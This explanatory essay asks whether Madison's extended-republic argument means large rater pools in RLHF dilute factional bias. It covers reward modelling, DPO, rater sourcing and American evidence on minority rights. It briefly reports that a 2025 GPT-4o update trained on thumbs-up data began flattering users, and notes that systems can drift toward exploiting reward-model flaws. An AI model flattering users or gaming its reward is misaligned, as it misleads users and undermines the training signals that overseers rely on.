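# Madison's extended republic argument and whether large pools of raters dilute factions in AI training

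## How people's ratings shape an AI system

In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), James Madison argued that a large republic with many different interests protects minorities better than a small one, because an oppressive majority is less likely to form there and finds it harder to act. Companies now train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on people's ratings of their answers. These raters can be very numerous and can disagree about religion, politics, manners and much else. If Madison was right about republics, a developer might hope that a large enough pool of raters would keep any one group's prejudices out of the finished system. Whether that hope is sound depends a good deal on who the raters are and what the training procedure does with their judgments.

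### From a comparison to a change in behaviour

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, and then on a smaller set of sample answers so that it responds to instructions instead of merely continuing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, explains why developers then also train it on people's ratings. Good sample answers are expensive to write, and for qualities like politeness or tone there is often no single correct answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

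Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that observation. The developer has the system generate two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater, a person paid or recruited to judge AI outputs, chooses between them. Each choice between two responses is called a pairwise comparison. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of various language models. Someone asked for the name of South Africa's president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. In the standard set-up, the training data contains the prompt, the winning response and the losing response, but not who the rater was or why they made that choice.

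When several raters judge the same pair, the developer has to merge their verdicts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of what raters are for, describes two options. The developer can pass on only the majority's verdict or the percentage of raters on each side. A 60–40 split enters the data as a plain win under the first option and as 60–40 under the second.

Next the developer fits a reward model, which gives any response a single score. The developer usually starts with an existing language model and replaces the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. The developer then adjusts the whole model until its scores match the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. Raters see only a tiny fraction of what the system will write, so the reward model is used to extend their judgments to prompts and responses that nobody has rated.

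To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, e is the constant 2.718…, and β is how sharply choices follow the scores. Liu and colleagues set β to 1. Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The formula then gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so raters should choose A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. If the scores are equal, the figure is 50, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is about 95. Raising β from 1 to 3 has the same effect as tripling the gap between the scores.

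In training, the developer knows the choices and works backward to the scores. If raters chose A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1. With many prompts and responses, the developer looks for the scores that make the whole set of recorded choices most probable. Only gaps enter the formula, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the data as well as scores of 102 and 101. Comparisons can therefore establish that raters liked A more than B, but not that A was good.

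The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The system writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Left unchecked, this process tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and the system can drift towards responses that exploit its flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and train the system to maximise

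average score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the trained system and its probability under the starting model, averaged over the responses that the trained system writes. The number λ sets the strength of the pull back towards the starting model, and changing it can greatly change the system's behaviour even when the ratings stay the same. If the starting model gives two responses equally often and their scores differ by 1, the system that maximises this quantity gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when λ is 1 and more than 99% of the time when λ is 0.2.

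Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the system directly from the same pairwise comparisons. It raises the probability of winning responses relative to losing ones, while again keeping the system close to the starting model. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, connects DPO to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Coyne points out that most questions about whose judgments count apply to both DPO and RLHF, since both start from the same choices by the same people.

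### Where the judgments come from

Hired raters supply only part of what a commercial system now learns from. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Developers can answer such questions in several ways, and only some of the questions involve matters on which social groups disagree.

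General raters are the closest thing to the public in Madison's argument. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes hiring workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). These judgments directly involve contested values. A rater cannot choose between two answers about immigration, or decide whether a joke about a religion is harmful, without some moral view.

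Whose moral view a system learns depends partly on its developer. Coyne contrasts two well-known papers from 2022. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, stated that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and treated 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Anthropic's researchers mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They did not select for agreement, and they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Both papers are four years old, and practice may have changed. The contrast still matters for Madison's question, because a pool filtered for agreement with the developer can grow much larger without becoming much more varied.

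Developers also pay experts. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it works with experienced professionals to create data that represents real-world knowledge work. It does not separate ratings from other things these professionals might produce, such as tasks and sample answers. Much expert judgment is technical, and religious or political groups do not divide over whether a piece of code is secure or a tax calculation follows the rules. But some expert judgment is not purely technical. A doctor who rates answers about assisted dying, for example, is using more than medical knowledge.

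User feedback comes from ordinary customers as they use a product, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and choices between two answers shown side by side. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was trained partly on thumbs data, then withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter people. Users rate answers without instructions, so a thumbs-down can mean that an answer was false, rude, or true but unwelcome. Contested values certainly enter training through this feedback, mixed with everything else that pleases or annoys people.

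A fourth source of judgment is another AI system. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares responses in place of a person. Coyne notes that this is much cheaper than hiring people, and that in early studies it did about as well on benchmarks or better. In constitutional AI, the grading model applies a written list of principles, which Anthropic has described as drawing in part on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The choice of principles reflects the preferences of the people who make it. The grading model must also interpret words like "harmful", and according to Coyne, it does so using patterns in the text its developer first trained it on. The values are therefore as contested as before, but for Madison's purposes a million verdicts from one grader with one list of principles look much more like one opinion than a million.

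Software can check some responses automatically, such as the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. The developer can then reward the system for correct responses. The developer still decides which skills to test, but no one's moral or political outlook affects the verdict on a particular answer. For a system trained to do mathematics and write software, much of the training therefore doesn't depend on raters' views, but no such check exists for questions about religion or immigration.

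### How many people take part

The largest available figure is OpenAI's count of its weekly users, which *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) put at 1.2 billion. That is about three hundred times the population counted in the first United States census in 1790. A rater pool is everyone whose judgments enter the training data, so the number of users should not be treated as its size.

OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* says the company does not train on what business, enterprise and education customers type, or on what passes through its API, unless those customers opt in. Personal accounts are included by default, but their owners can opt out. OpenAI says only that it "may use" interactions from these accounts to train its models. It said it had trained GPT-6 Astra on data from its other products, but not on people's interactions with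 GPT-6 Astra itself.

Contributing a conversation is different from contributing a judgment. Someone who chats every day but never clicks a thumb may supply text for training without telling anyone which answers were better. People who have opted out of training can still contribute judgments. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that they can send feedback, and that this feedback includes the entire conversation around it. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that from 25 September 2025 Anthropic could train on consumer chats unless the user turned the setting off, and that it could still process material that users reported through feedback buttons.

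If one weekly user in a thousand gave usable feedback, OpenAI would receive it from 1.2 million people. If one in a hundred thousand did, the number would be 12,000. These documents don't show which figure is closer to the truth. Even an exact count wouldn't show how evenly the feedback is spread, since a small number of people who click constantly could supply most of the clicks.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's system card do not give even the number of hired raters. OpenAI's summary follows a form for regulators in the European Union, which has fields for the amount of text, images, audio and video. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) and more than a billion images. The form has no field for the number of people who judged the model's answers, and OpenAI does not report how many raters it used, how many users gave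 feedback, or how many ratings it collected. Anthropic's system card has two sentences on crowd workers. They cover the kinds of work and the company's standards for pay and working conditions, but not how many workers there are, where they live or anything about their backgrounds.

To apply Madison's argument to either company's system, someone would need to know more than the number of raters. They would need to know each group's share of the judgments, by country, language, religion or politics, as well as how many raters see each pair of responses and what the developer does when those raters disagree. They would also need to know how much human ratings count relative to AI graders and automatic checks. OpenAI has written that the relative weighting of its reward signals shapes the behaviour that training produces, but it did not give the weights. The research literature supplies only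 some of the missing information. Coyne surveyed landmark papers and found that developers often explain their choices about raters incompletely or not at all.

The companies presumably hold most of this information. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the rater pool behind a given product is large and varied, like Madison's extended republic, or a small, less varied group that submits many ratings. Researchers have to rely on public datasets such as PRISM, experiments with raters they recruit, and mathematical analysis of the training procedure.

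## Madison's argument that a large republic restrains majority factions

In early 1787 the thirteen American states belonged to a loose confederation with a weak congress. That summer a convention in Philadelphia drafted a constitution for a much stronger national government, which each state then had to accept or reject. James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote the *Federalist* essays for New York newspapers to win support for the constitution in that state. Madison's *Federalist* No. 10 appeared on 22 November 1787. Many educated readers believed that only small republics survive, so Madison had to show that joining thirteen republics into one would make citizens' rights safer.

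### The case for small republics

The usual authority for that belief was the French political philosopher Montesquieu. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he argued that a large republic contains men of great fortune, who come to think they can win glory by oppressing their fellow citizens. He also argued that the public good gets lost there among "a thousand private views", while people in a small republic can see it more easily. The political theorist Jacob Levy separates two arguments in this, one about motives and one about knowledge. People in a large state feel the common good less strongly, and they would struggle to work out what it was even if they wanted to serve it.

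Montesquieu knew that small republics are easy to conquer. In Book 9 of *The Spirit of the Laws*, he proposed that they form confederations. Anyone who seized too much power in one member state would alarm the others, and those still free could resist.

A New York opponent of the new constitution, who signed as "Brutus", quoted Montesquieu's passage on small republics in a newspaper letter of 18 October 1787. *Brutus, no. 1* also argues that an assembly small enough to do business could not know the minds of so many people, while one large enough to know them would be unwieldy. Brutus held that the "manners, sentiments, and interests" of a republic's citizens should be similar, because otherwise the representatives of each part would spend their time striving against the rest. Madison took Brutus seriously, writing three days later that a new combatant "strikes at the foundation" of the proposed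 constitution, according to Ball (2012) in *Letters of Brutus*.

*Federalist* No. 10 came out five weeks after Brutus's letter and reads much like a reply, but Madison had worked out the argument earlier. It appears in his April 1787 notes, *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, and in his 6 June speech to the convention, which *Debating the Virginia Plan (June 6-7)* reprints. He agreed with Brutus that Americans had clashing interests, but he thought the clash would protect them.

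### Why voting stops some factions and not others

Madison defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by a shared passion or interest against the rights of others or "the permanent and aggregate interests of the community". People who share an opinion, however many, are a faction only if what they want would violate other people's rights or harm the community.

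Madison considered two ways to remove the causes of faction and rejected both. A government could abolish the liberty that allows factions to form, but he thought this would do more harm than faction itself. It could also try to give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thought was impossible. People reason imperfectly, and self-love attaches them to their own conclusions. They also differ in their abilities, so under a government that protects those abilities they end up with different amounts and kinds of property. Madison thought unequal property was the most common and lasting source of faction. People also formed factions over religion and loyalty to rival leaders, and where they had no serious grounds for conflict, trivial differences were enough to divide them.

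Madison also argued that citizens could not rely on wise rulers to settle these conflicts fairly. No one may be the judge in their own case, he observed, yet legislators routinely do something close to that. When a legislature considers a law about private debts, creditors are a party on one side and debtors on the other, and the larger party decides. Enlightened statesmen might do better, but they "will not always be at the helm".

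If the causes of faction must stay, a constitution can only limit their effects. Madison thought ordinary voting was enough to defeat a minority faction. The minority can obstruct the government and disturb society, but it cannot turn its wishes into law while the majority votes against it. He had been less confident in *Vices*, where he noted that a minority can overpower a majority if it includes most of the people with military skill and great wealth, and that a third of the voters can prevail if people without the vote join them. He added that where slavery existed, the theory that majorities hold power was "still more fallacious". Voting therefore defeats a minority faction only where votes decide the outcome, and it does not protect people who have no vote.

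Voting gives a majority faction legal power. In *Vices*, Madison considered three motives that might restrain it and found each weak. A majority might see that fair dealing serves its long-term good, but nations forget this as easily as individuals do. It might care about its reputation, but reputation depends on public opinion, which within a society is the opinion of the majority. He doubted that anyone in Rhode Island who favoured paper money, which let debtors repay creditors in depreciated notes, had ever asked how the policy looked in France, or even in Massachusetts. The third motive was religion, but members of assemblies who had sworn oaths still voted together for things their consciences would have rejected in private, and religion could itself become a reason to oppress.

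That leaves two remedies. Either something must prevent a majority from sharing a passion or interest at the same time, or a majority that does share one must be unable to "concert," Madison's word for finding one another and acting together. A small direct democracy, in which all citizens meet and govern in person, offers neither remedy, because its few citizens are likely to share interests and governing brings them together.

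### Three ways in which size might help

Madison proposed restraining majority factions with an extended republic, a large representative state containing many different interests. He expected the variety of interests to make a majority faction less likely to form, the republic's size to make it harder for such a faction to act together, and its elections to produce better representatives.

Madison's argument from variety is that a small society probably contains few distinct interests, so one of them will often include more than half the citizens. A larger territory brings in more interests and makes it less likely that a majority will share a motive to violate other people's rights. In *The Federalist 51* (February 1788), Madison compared this with religion. Where there are many sects, none can outlaw the others by its own votes, and he expected many interests to protect civil rights in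 the same way.

Madison argued that even if variety failed to prevent a majority from sharing an unjust motive, its members, spread over a large country, would find it hard to discover their own strength and act in unison. A factious leader might "kindle a flame" in one state but could not spread it through the rest, which is close to Montesquieu's reasoning about confederations. Madison added that people who know their purpose is dishonourable are wary of revealing it, and that this holds them back more as they need more people's help. In an invented example, if each person approached has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, recruiting 10 people carries a risk of exposure of about 10%, and recruiting 300 carries a risk of about 95%. But this wariness restrains only people who feel they have something to hide, so a majority that believes itself righteous can still organise in public.

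The Scottish philosopher David Hume had made a similar case a generation before. In *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth*, he rejected the view that no large state could become a republic. He wrote that a republic is harder to establish in a large country than in a city, but easier to keep steady once established. He reasoned that people in a city live so close together that popular moods spread to all of them, while the parts of a large state are so far apart that it is hard for intrigue, prejudice or passion to push them all into a bad measure.

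Hume also thought that separation improves people's judgment, a point missing from *Federalist* No. 10. His imaginary commonwealth has 10,000 representatives, who meet in a hundred separate county assemblies. In a huge assembly, he argued, an absurd idea spreads from member to member until everyone accepts it. If the members are apart, good sense should prevail even when each has only "middling sense". Raters who work alone are in a similar position. Working alone stops them from copying one another's mistakes, but it doesn't correct prejudices they already share.

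Refinement is Madison's idea that elected representatives filter and improve the public's views. He gave two reasons why large republics should choose better representatives. First, a legislature needs enough members to prevent a few from plotting together but few enough to avoid confusion, so its size cannot grow in proportion to the population. If one citizen in a hundred is fit to serve, a republic of 10,000 people with 50 seats has two fit candidates per seat, while a republic of a million with 200 seats has 50 per seat. Second, a candidate would find it harder to win over a large electorate by trickery than a small one.

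Madison attached more warnings to refinement than to the other two mechanisms. Men "of factious tempers" might win elections and then betray the people. A representative with too many constituents would know too little about their circumstances, and one with too few would be too attached to local interests. He thought the new constitution struck a good balance by leaving local matters to the states. In *Vices* he had written that experience showed ambition and personal interest to be the most common motives for seeking office. A larger supply of fit candidates helps only if voters choose them, and Madison said that factions were less dangerous in a large republic mainly because it had more citizens and more territory.

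### An example with five districts

Suppose five districts have 100 voters each. In the first district, 60 voters are debtors who want a law cancelling debts, and in each of the other four, 20 are. If the first district governs itself, its debtors can pass the law even though the other 40 voters object. If all five districts unite under one government, debtors make up 60 + (4 × 20) = 140 of the 500 voters, or 28%. They are then 111 votes short of the 251 they need for a majority.

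Now suppose that debtors are 60 of the 100 voters in each of the five districts. Before union they control every district. After union they are 300 of the 500 voters, which is still 60%. Adding a thousand more districts of the same kind would not change that share.

When districts unite, a group's share of the whole is the average of its shares in the separate districts, weighted by population. Union therefore weakens a group where it was strongest and strengthens it where it was weakest. Sometimes this makes things worse. Suppose there are five districts of equal size, and debtors are 60% of three and 45% of the other two. Debtors are then 54% of the whole. Creditors in the last two districts were safe before union, but now debtors can outvote them.

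Madison argued that enlarging a republic restrains the majority only because its members are then less likely to share an interest and find it harder to combine. Greater numbers alone do not protect the minority. In *Vices* he imagined three people, two of whom share an interest opposed to the rights of the third, and asked whether the third would be secure. He then asked whether two thousand people would be any less likely to encroach on one thousand. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, a letter of 24 October 1787, he raised the figures to 200,000 and 100,000. At every scale he concluded that a shared interest would sway a large majority as much as a small one.

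In the first example, where debtors are 28% of the voters, Madison's argument works only if the other 360 voters are themselves divided, for instance into farmers, merchants and manufacturers, and if those divisions still matter to them when the subject is debt. Suppose instead that all 360 are creditors who want to imprison anyone who misses a payment. Union has then replaced a debtor majority in one district with a creditor majority of 72% everywhere, and debtors in the first district have lost the protection of their local majority.

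*How Democracies Polarize* (Huang, Siegenfeld and Gelman, 2022) describes such patterns mathematically. It divides the variance of opinion in a country, a measure of how much people differ, into differences within districts and differences between them. If each debtor counts as 1 and everyone else as 0, the total variance in the first example is 0.2016, with 0.176 within districts and 0.0256 between them. When debtors are 60% of every district, the total is 0.24, all of it within districts. Huang and colleagues point out that when opinions are evenly mixed across a country, people settle most of their disagreements locally and national politics is less polarised.

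A calm national legislature may still leave a minority unprotected. If each of the five evenly mixed districts elects one member by majority vote, debtors can choose all five. The members will then agree about cancelling debts because no creditor's candidate won a seat. In the first example, debtors can choose only one of the five. Electing representatives by district can therefore give every seat to a majority of 60% if it is spread evenly.

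### Limits that Madison accepted

Brutus had also noticed that distance makes it hard for people to act together, and counted this against the constitution. People in Georgia and New Hampshire "would not know one another's mind", Brutus wrote, and so could not join forces to replace bad representatives. The distance that keeps an unjust majority from forming would also keep citizens from defending themselves against their rulers.

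Madison conceded this in private, telling Jefferson that his doctrine held only for a republic of middling size, because in one too extensive "a defensive concert may be rendered too difficult" against those in power. He was more optimistic in public, writing in *Federalist* No. 51 that a larger society is more capable of governing itself "provided it lie within a practicable sphere", and that dividing power between the nation and the states could make that sphere very large. He did not explain how to tell when a republic had become too large.

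The same obstacles also hold back majorities with good aims. The 140 debtors in the example are 111 votes short whether they want to cheat honest lenders or escape fraudulent ones. Madison's remark about distrust partly answers this, since people with honest purposes have less reason for secrecy. He also claimed that in such a varied country, a majority of the whole could seldom form on principles other than justice and the general good. That seems too hopeful, because several groups can trade favours and leave the burden to whoever is outside the deal, and having more groups makes more such deals possible.

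In *Federalist* No. 51, Madison preferred to rely on the variety of citizens to protect minorities. He rejected the alternative of creating "a will in the community independent of the majority", such as a hereditary king. He called this a precarious security because an independent power may side with an unjust majority as easily as with a wronged minority, or may turn against both.

Variety makes an unjust majority unlikely, but one can still form. *James Madison and the Legitimacy of Majority Factions* (Weiner, 2013) argues that Madison believed such a majority was still entitled to rule. On this reading, majority rule is a method for making decisions and justice is a standard for judging them, so a decision can be both unjust and legitimate. Citizens owe obedience because they have consented, at least tacitly, to the method. Madison tried to prevent factious majorities from forming, but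 he did not want to give anyone authority over them.

Weiner tests this reading against the Missouri Compromise of 1820, which he argues Madison considered factious but accepted anyway. Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and banned slavery across most of the remaining Louisiana Territory. Madison seems to have regarded the ban as a violation of southern slaveholders' property rights by a northern majority. Yet he wrote that nothing within the constitution could control such a majority except "sound arguments and conciliatory expostulations".

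Other scholars believe that Madison put rights first, and his letter to Jefferson gives them some support. In it, Madison defended a proposal, rejected by the convention, to let the national government veto state laws. One of his reasons was "to secure individuals" against encroachments on their rights. Weiner interprets the veto as a way to protect national majorities from the states, which fits that passage poorly because Madison listed the protection of individuals as a separate purpose. Still, the veto would have given the final decision on state laws to a national legislature, which answers to a national majority. In the letter, Madison is willing to overrule a local majority, which is compatible with Weiner's main claim.

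Missouri also shows that identifying a faction depends on whose rights count. In Madison's account, the slaveholders were the wronged minority. The people they enslaved had no vote, and their rights did not count in deciding which side was the faction.

### From citizens to raters

The main parts of Madison's republic have rough counterparts in AI training.

| In the republic | In AI training | Where the comparison is weak |
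|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Raters, and users who give feedback | Many people whom the system affects contribute no judgments |
| Votes | Pairwise comparisons and thumbs-up clicks | One person may supply thousands |
| Interests and sects | Values, tastes and beliefs that raters share | Raters often have nothing to gain from the result |
| Laws | The behaviour of the trained model | Users can switch products more easily than countries |
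| Representatives | Expert raters | The developer chooses them, and other raters do not |
| A will independent of the majority | The developer | Madison wanted to avoid relying on one |

How well the comparison fits depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to decide, supply evidence about a question, or have authority to settle it. Raters with authority resemble a "mini-legislature", and only they are much like Madison's citizens. Coyne thinks they could have such authority only if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. Raters who extend the developer's judgment are more like clerks. The developer can overrule them at any time, and a majority among them has no special standing.

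In the letter to Jefferson, Madison wrote that if all citizens had exactly the same interests, they could disagree only about what was good for the whole, and the majority's opinion would be the safest guide. Raters who supply evidence face a question of this kind when they judge whether an answer about the boiling point of water is correct. Nobody's rights are at stake, and adding independent raters should make the verdict more reliable. Madison designed the extended republic for conflicts of interest or passion, in which the majority may knowingly harm everyone else.

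The five-district example applies directly to raters if countries take the place of districts, and raters who mark down any respectful answer about a certain religion take the place of debtors. If 60 of the first 100 raters do this, hiring 400 more from the same country, with the same attitudes, leaves the share at 60%. Hiring 100 from each of four other countries where only 20 in 100 do it lowers the share to 28%. Whether 28% is low enough to protect believers depends on how the developer combines the judgments, because training does not work like a single vote in a legislature.

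Coordination matters much less in training than in politics. Scattered debtors have to find one another, agree on a bill and get it through a legislature. Raters who share a preference only have to express it, one comparison at a time, because the developer chooses the questions and the training procedure adds up the answers. A majority can therefore shape the model even if its members don't know the others exist. Organised campaigns are a further danger. Of Madison's two remedies, only preventing a common motive offers much protection against uncoordinated ratings.

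If that remedy fails, the outvoted people are in a different position from Madison's defeated minority. On Weiner's reading, citizens must accept an unjust result because they have agreed to majority rule. A chatbot's users have made no such agreement with its raters, and most do not know who the raters are. They depend on the developer to notice and correct the problem. The developer is then the independent will that Madison called precarious, and it may side with the majority of its customers.

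### Which rater majorities count as factions

The philosophy blog post *Factions, insurrections, and the Federalist Papers* illustrates Madison's definition of a faction with two examples. Ku Klux Klan members who tried to frighten Black citizens away from voting were a faction, because they aimed to take away other people's rights. Citizens who want their city to build a new park are not a faction, even if they campaign hard for it.

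A majority of raters who like short answers resembles the people who want a park. If 70% of raters prefer brevity and the model becomes terse, users who enjoy detail lose a little convenience, but they can ask for a longer answer and nobody's rights suffer. Raters who mark down respectful answers about a religion because they dislike its followers are close to a faction in Madison's full sense, because they share a passion directed against other people.

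Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose most raters read easily and mark down answers that define every term and break a task into small steps. A model trained on their ratings will give fewer such answers, even to an adult with poor literacy who asks how to fill in a disability benefits form. The raters meant no harm and gained nothing, so Madison would probably not have called them a faction. But their preference may have the same effect as a faction's, because it removes help that someone else depends on.

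Madison's definition does not settle whether that person had a right to the help. The political scientist Robert Dahl later complained that Madison had defined such rights too vaguely for anyone to identify a faction with confidence. For a chatbot, it may be more practical to ask what the outvoted people lose and whether they can easily get it back. A user who wants more detail can ask for it, but one who cannot follow the instructions for a benefits form may not know that the model could have explained them more plainly.

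## Whether size has protected minorities in politics

Madison predicted how real republics would behave, so experience can count for or against his argument. Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956; expanded edition 2013) raised two objections that bear on any test of this prediction. Dahl argued that Madison gave no workable way to tell a faction from any other group, and that size should affect good majorities in the same way as bad ones.

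### Dahl's objections and the replies

Dahl restated Madison's theory as a list of definitions and hypotheses. In this version, tyranny is "every severe deprivation of a natural right", and a republic avoids it only if something prevents factions from acting against citizens' rights or the community's lasting interests. Recognising a faction therefore requires knowing which rights people have. Madison's contemporaries agreed about natural rights only in very general terms, and Dahl knew of no follower of Madison who had a satisfactory rule for when a government's limits on a right become tyrannical.

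Madison's theory is hard to test because each side in a dispute can call the other a faction. Creditors can say that a law cancelling debts violates their property rights, and debtors can say that a law imprisoning them violates their liberty. A defender of Madison could describe any winning majority in a large republic as serving the general good, so no election result would count against the theory.

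Researchers avoid the problem by deciding in advance which groups and rights to study. In *Majority Rule*, a dissertation on popular votes and minority rights, Lewis (2008) counts only groups that have faced discrimination or a different legal standard from the majority, which excludes small groups such as vegans. Lewis then looks only at policies that explicitly affect such a group's equality under the law, opportunities or privacy. This makes Madison's claim testable but also changes it, because Madison worried that newly powerful poorer voters would harm the wealthy. The modern studies provide evidence on whether size protects racial, linguistic and sexual minorities, but little on whether it protects creditors.

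Dahl's other objection, that size also holds back just majorities, is harder to work around, and Madison's remark about distrust among dishonourable people answers only part of it. Delay does seem to hurt a majority moved by passing anger more than one with a lasting grievance, but people still suffer while they wait for a just majority to form. Obstacles to new laws protect a minority that existing laws treat fairly, but they also make it harder to change laws that already oppress a minority.

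Other replies address Dahl's own position. Dahl thought that social conditions protect minorities more than constitutional devices do, and he proposed "polyarchy", a system in which many groups compete and none holds unchecked power. The essay *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory* argues that this alternative has the same aim as the theory Dahl rejected, which is to stop anyone from exercising power arbitrarily. Madison's variety of interests is also a social condition, so Dahl's conclusion damages that part of *Federalist* No. 10 less than it damages the separation of powers. In *Reflections on A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1991), Dahl conceded that he had misread Madison's *Federalist* No. 49, but this doesn't affect either of his objections.

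### Slavery and segregation

The first United States census, in 1790, counted about 700,000 enslaved people in a population of 3.9 million. By 1860 there were nearly 4 million in a population of 31 million. Slavery had grown as the republic expanded to the Pacific and came to contain many more churches, industries and immigrant communities than Madison had known.

Enslaved people had no vote, so the variety of opinion among voters could help them only if enough voters took their side. The Constitution even increased their owners' power by counting three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. This gave the slaveholding states more members than they would have had if only free people were counted. Enslaved people gained no protection from being a local majority either, as they were in South Carolina and Mississippi in 1860. After the Civil War,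 Black men gained the vote, and in Mississippi they could outvote white men. White Mississippians used violence to keep them from the polls, and the state's 1890 constitution then added a poll tax and a literacy test that removed most of them from the rolls.

A defender of Madison can answer that the states, not the large republic, wrote the slave codes and the segregation laws. Madison expected small republics to oppress minorities, and he wanted a national veto over state laws. When Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, white segregationists controlled most southern state governments but were a minority in the nation, much like the debtors who are 60% of one district and 28% of the union.

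That answer is good as far as it goes, but the relief came very late. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and southern senators blocked them each time. In 1964 the Senate could pass the Civil Rights Act only after voting 71 to 29 to end debate. These episodes fit Dahl's complaint about good majorities, though senators used a procedural rule to stop the bills, and a small republic could have adopted the same rule. The country's size mattered because it let one region keep its own laws while most of the nation lived elsewhere and had other concerns.

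Racial prejudice also extended beyond the South. Four months after the Civil Rights Act became law, about 65% of California voters approved a ballot measure repealing the state's protections against discrimination in housing. California was by then the most populous state, with a great variety of industries, religions and national origins, yet most of its white voters voted for the repeal. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* places such votes in a longer series, including measures in several states that repealed school desegregation.

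### Popular votes on minorities' rights

About half the American states let citizens draft a law, collect signatures and put it to a popular vote, a procedure called an initiative. In a popular referendum, citizens petition for a vote on a law that the legislature has already passed. *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote* (Gamble, 1997) examined more than three decades of these votes in five areas: housing and public accommodations for racial minorities, school desegregation, gay rights, English-language laws and AIDS policies. According to Lewis, 78% of the measures restricting civil rights passed, against 33% of the other measures in the sample. The 33% rate is close to the long-run average of 38%, which comes from a count of more than 1,700 initiatives between 1898 and 1992 cited in *Citizens as Legislators* (Bowler, Donovan and Tolbert, 1998).

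The gap is large, but the count is limited as evidence about Madison for two reasons. Campaigners choose which measures to put on the ballot, and they may attack a minority only where they expect to win. Gamble also compared one kind of measure with another, not popular votes with what legislatures do. Gamble attributes the gap to the fact that a popular vote removes the filter of representation, so the study is mainly a test of refinement.

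Lewis tried to supply the missing comparison by studying states with and without popular lawmaking. Lewis also included laws that legislatures passed, which matters because legislators who fear an initiative may pass a milder version themselves. Across seven specific policies and three broader areas, minorities' rights tended to be at greater risk where citizens could make laws directly. Popular lawmaking brought policy closer to the majority's wishes, which seemed to hurt minorities when the majority was hostile to them.

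Todd Donovan and Shaun Bowler replied to Gamble in 1998 that the result depends on the size of the jurisdiction. Gamble had combined city and statewide votes, but if Madison is right, a minority should be in more danger in a city than in a state. Lewis reports that Donovan and Bowler found that statewide initiatives against gay rights passed less often than other kinds of initiative.

Their point could explain much of Gamble's result. The Williams Institute (2009), a research centre at a Californian law school, reports that Gamble counted 43 initiatives on gay rights, almost 60% of all the civil rights initiatives in the study. The institute extended the list of gay rights measures to 120 votes between 1974 and 2009, 92 of them local and 28 statewide. An overall success rate for such measures therefore reflects local votes more than statewide ones.

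Later statewide votes do not fit the size argument well. Between 1998 and 2008, voters in 30 states considered bans on same-sex marriage, and the institute's list leaves these votes out. Only Arizona's voters rejected a ban, narrowly, and they approved another two years later. Lewis counts twelve ballot measures on minority rights in ten states in 2006 alone, eleven of which went against the minority. Size did not protect the minority at the national level either. In 1996 Congress passed a law denying federal recognition to same-sex marriages, with votes of 342 to 67 in the House and 85 to 14 in the Senate.

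Vote shares help explain these results. Opponents of same-sex marriage were a majority in most states, much like the debtors who are 60% of every district. A statewide vote could defeat an anti-gay measure that would pass in a conservative town, but only if enough voters elsewhere in the state opposed it. In those years, too few voters opposed bans on same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court ended the remaining bans in 2015, so the final protection came from judges, who are about as close as the American system comes to the independent will that Madison distrusted.

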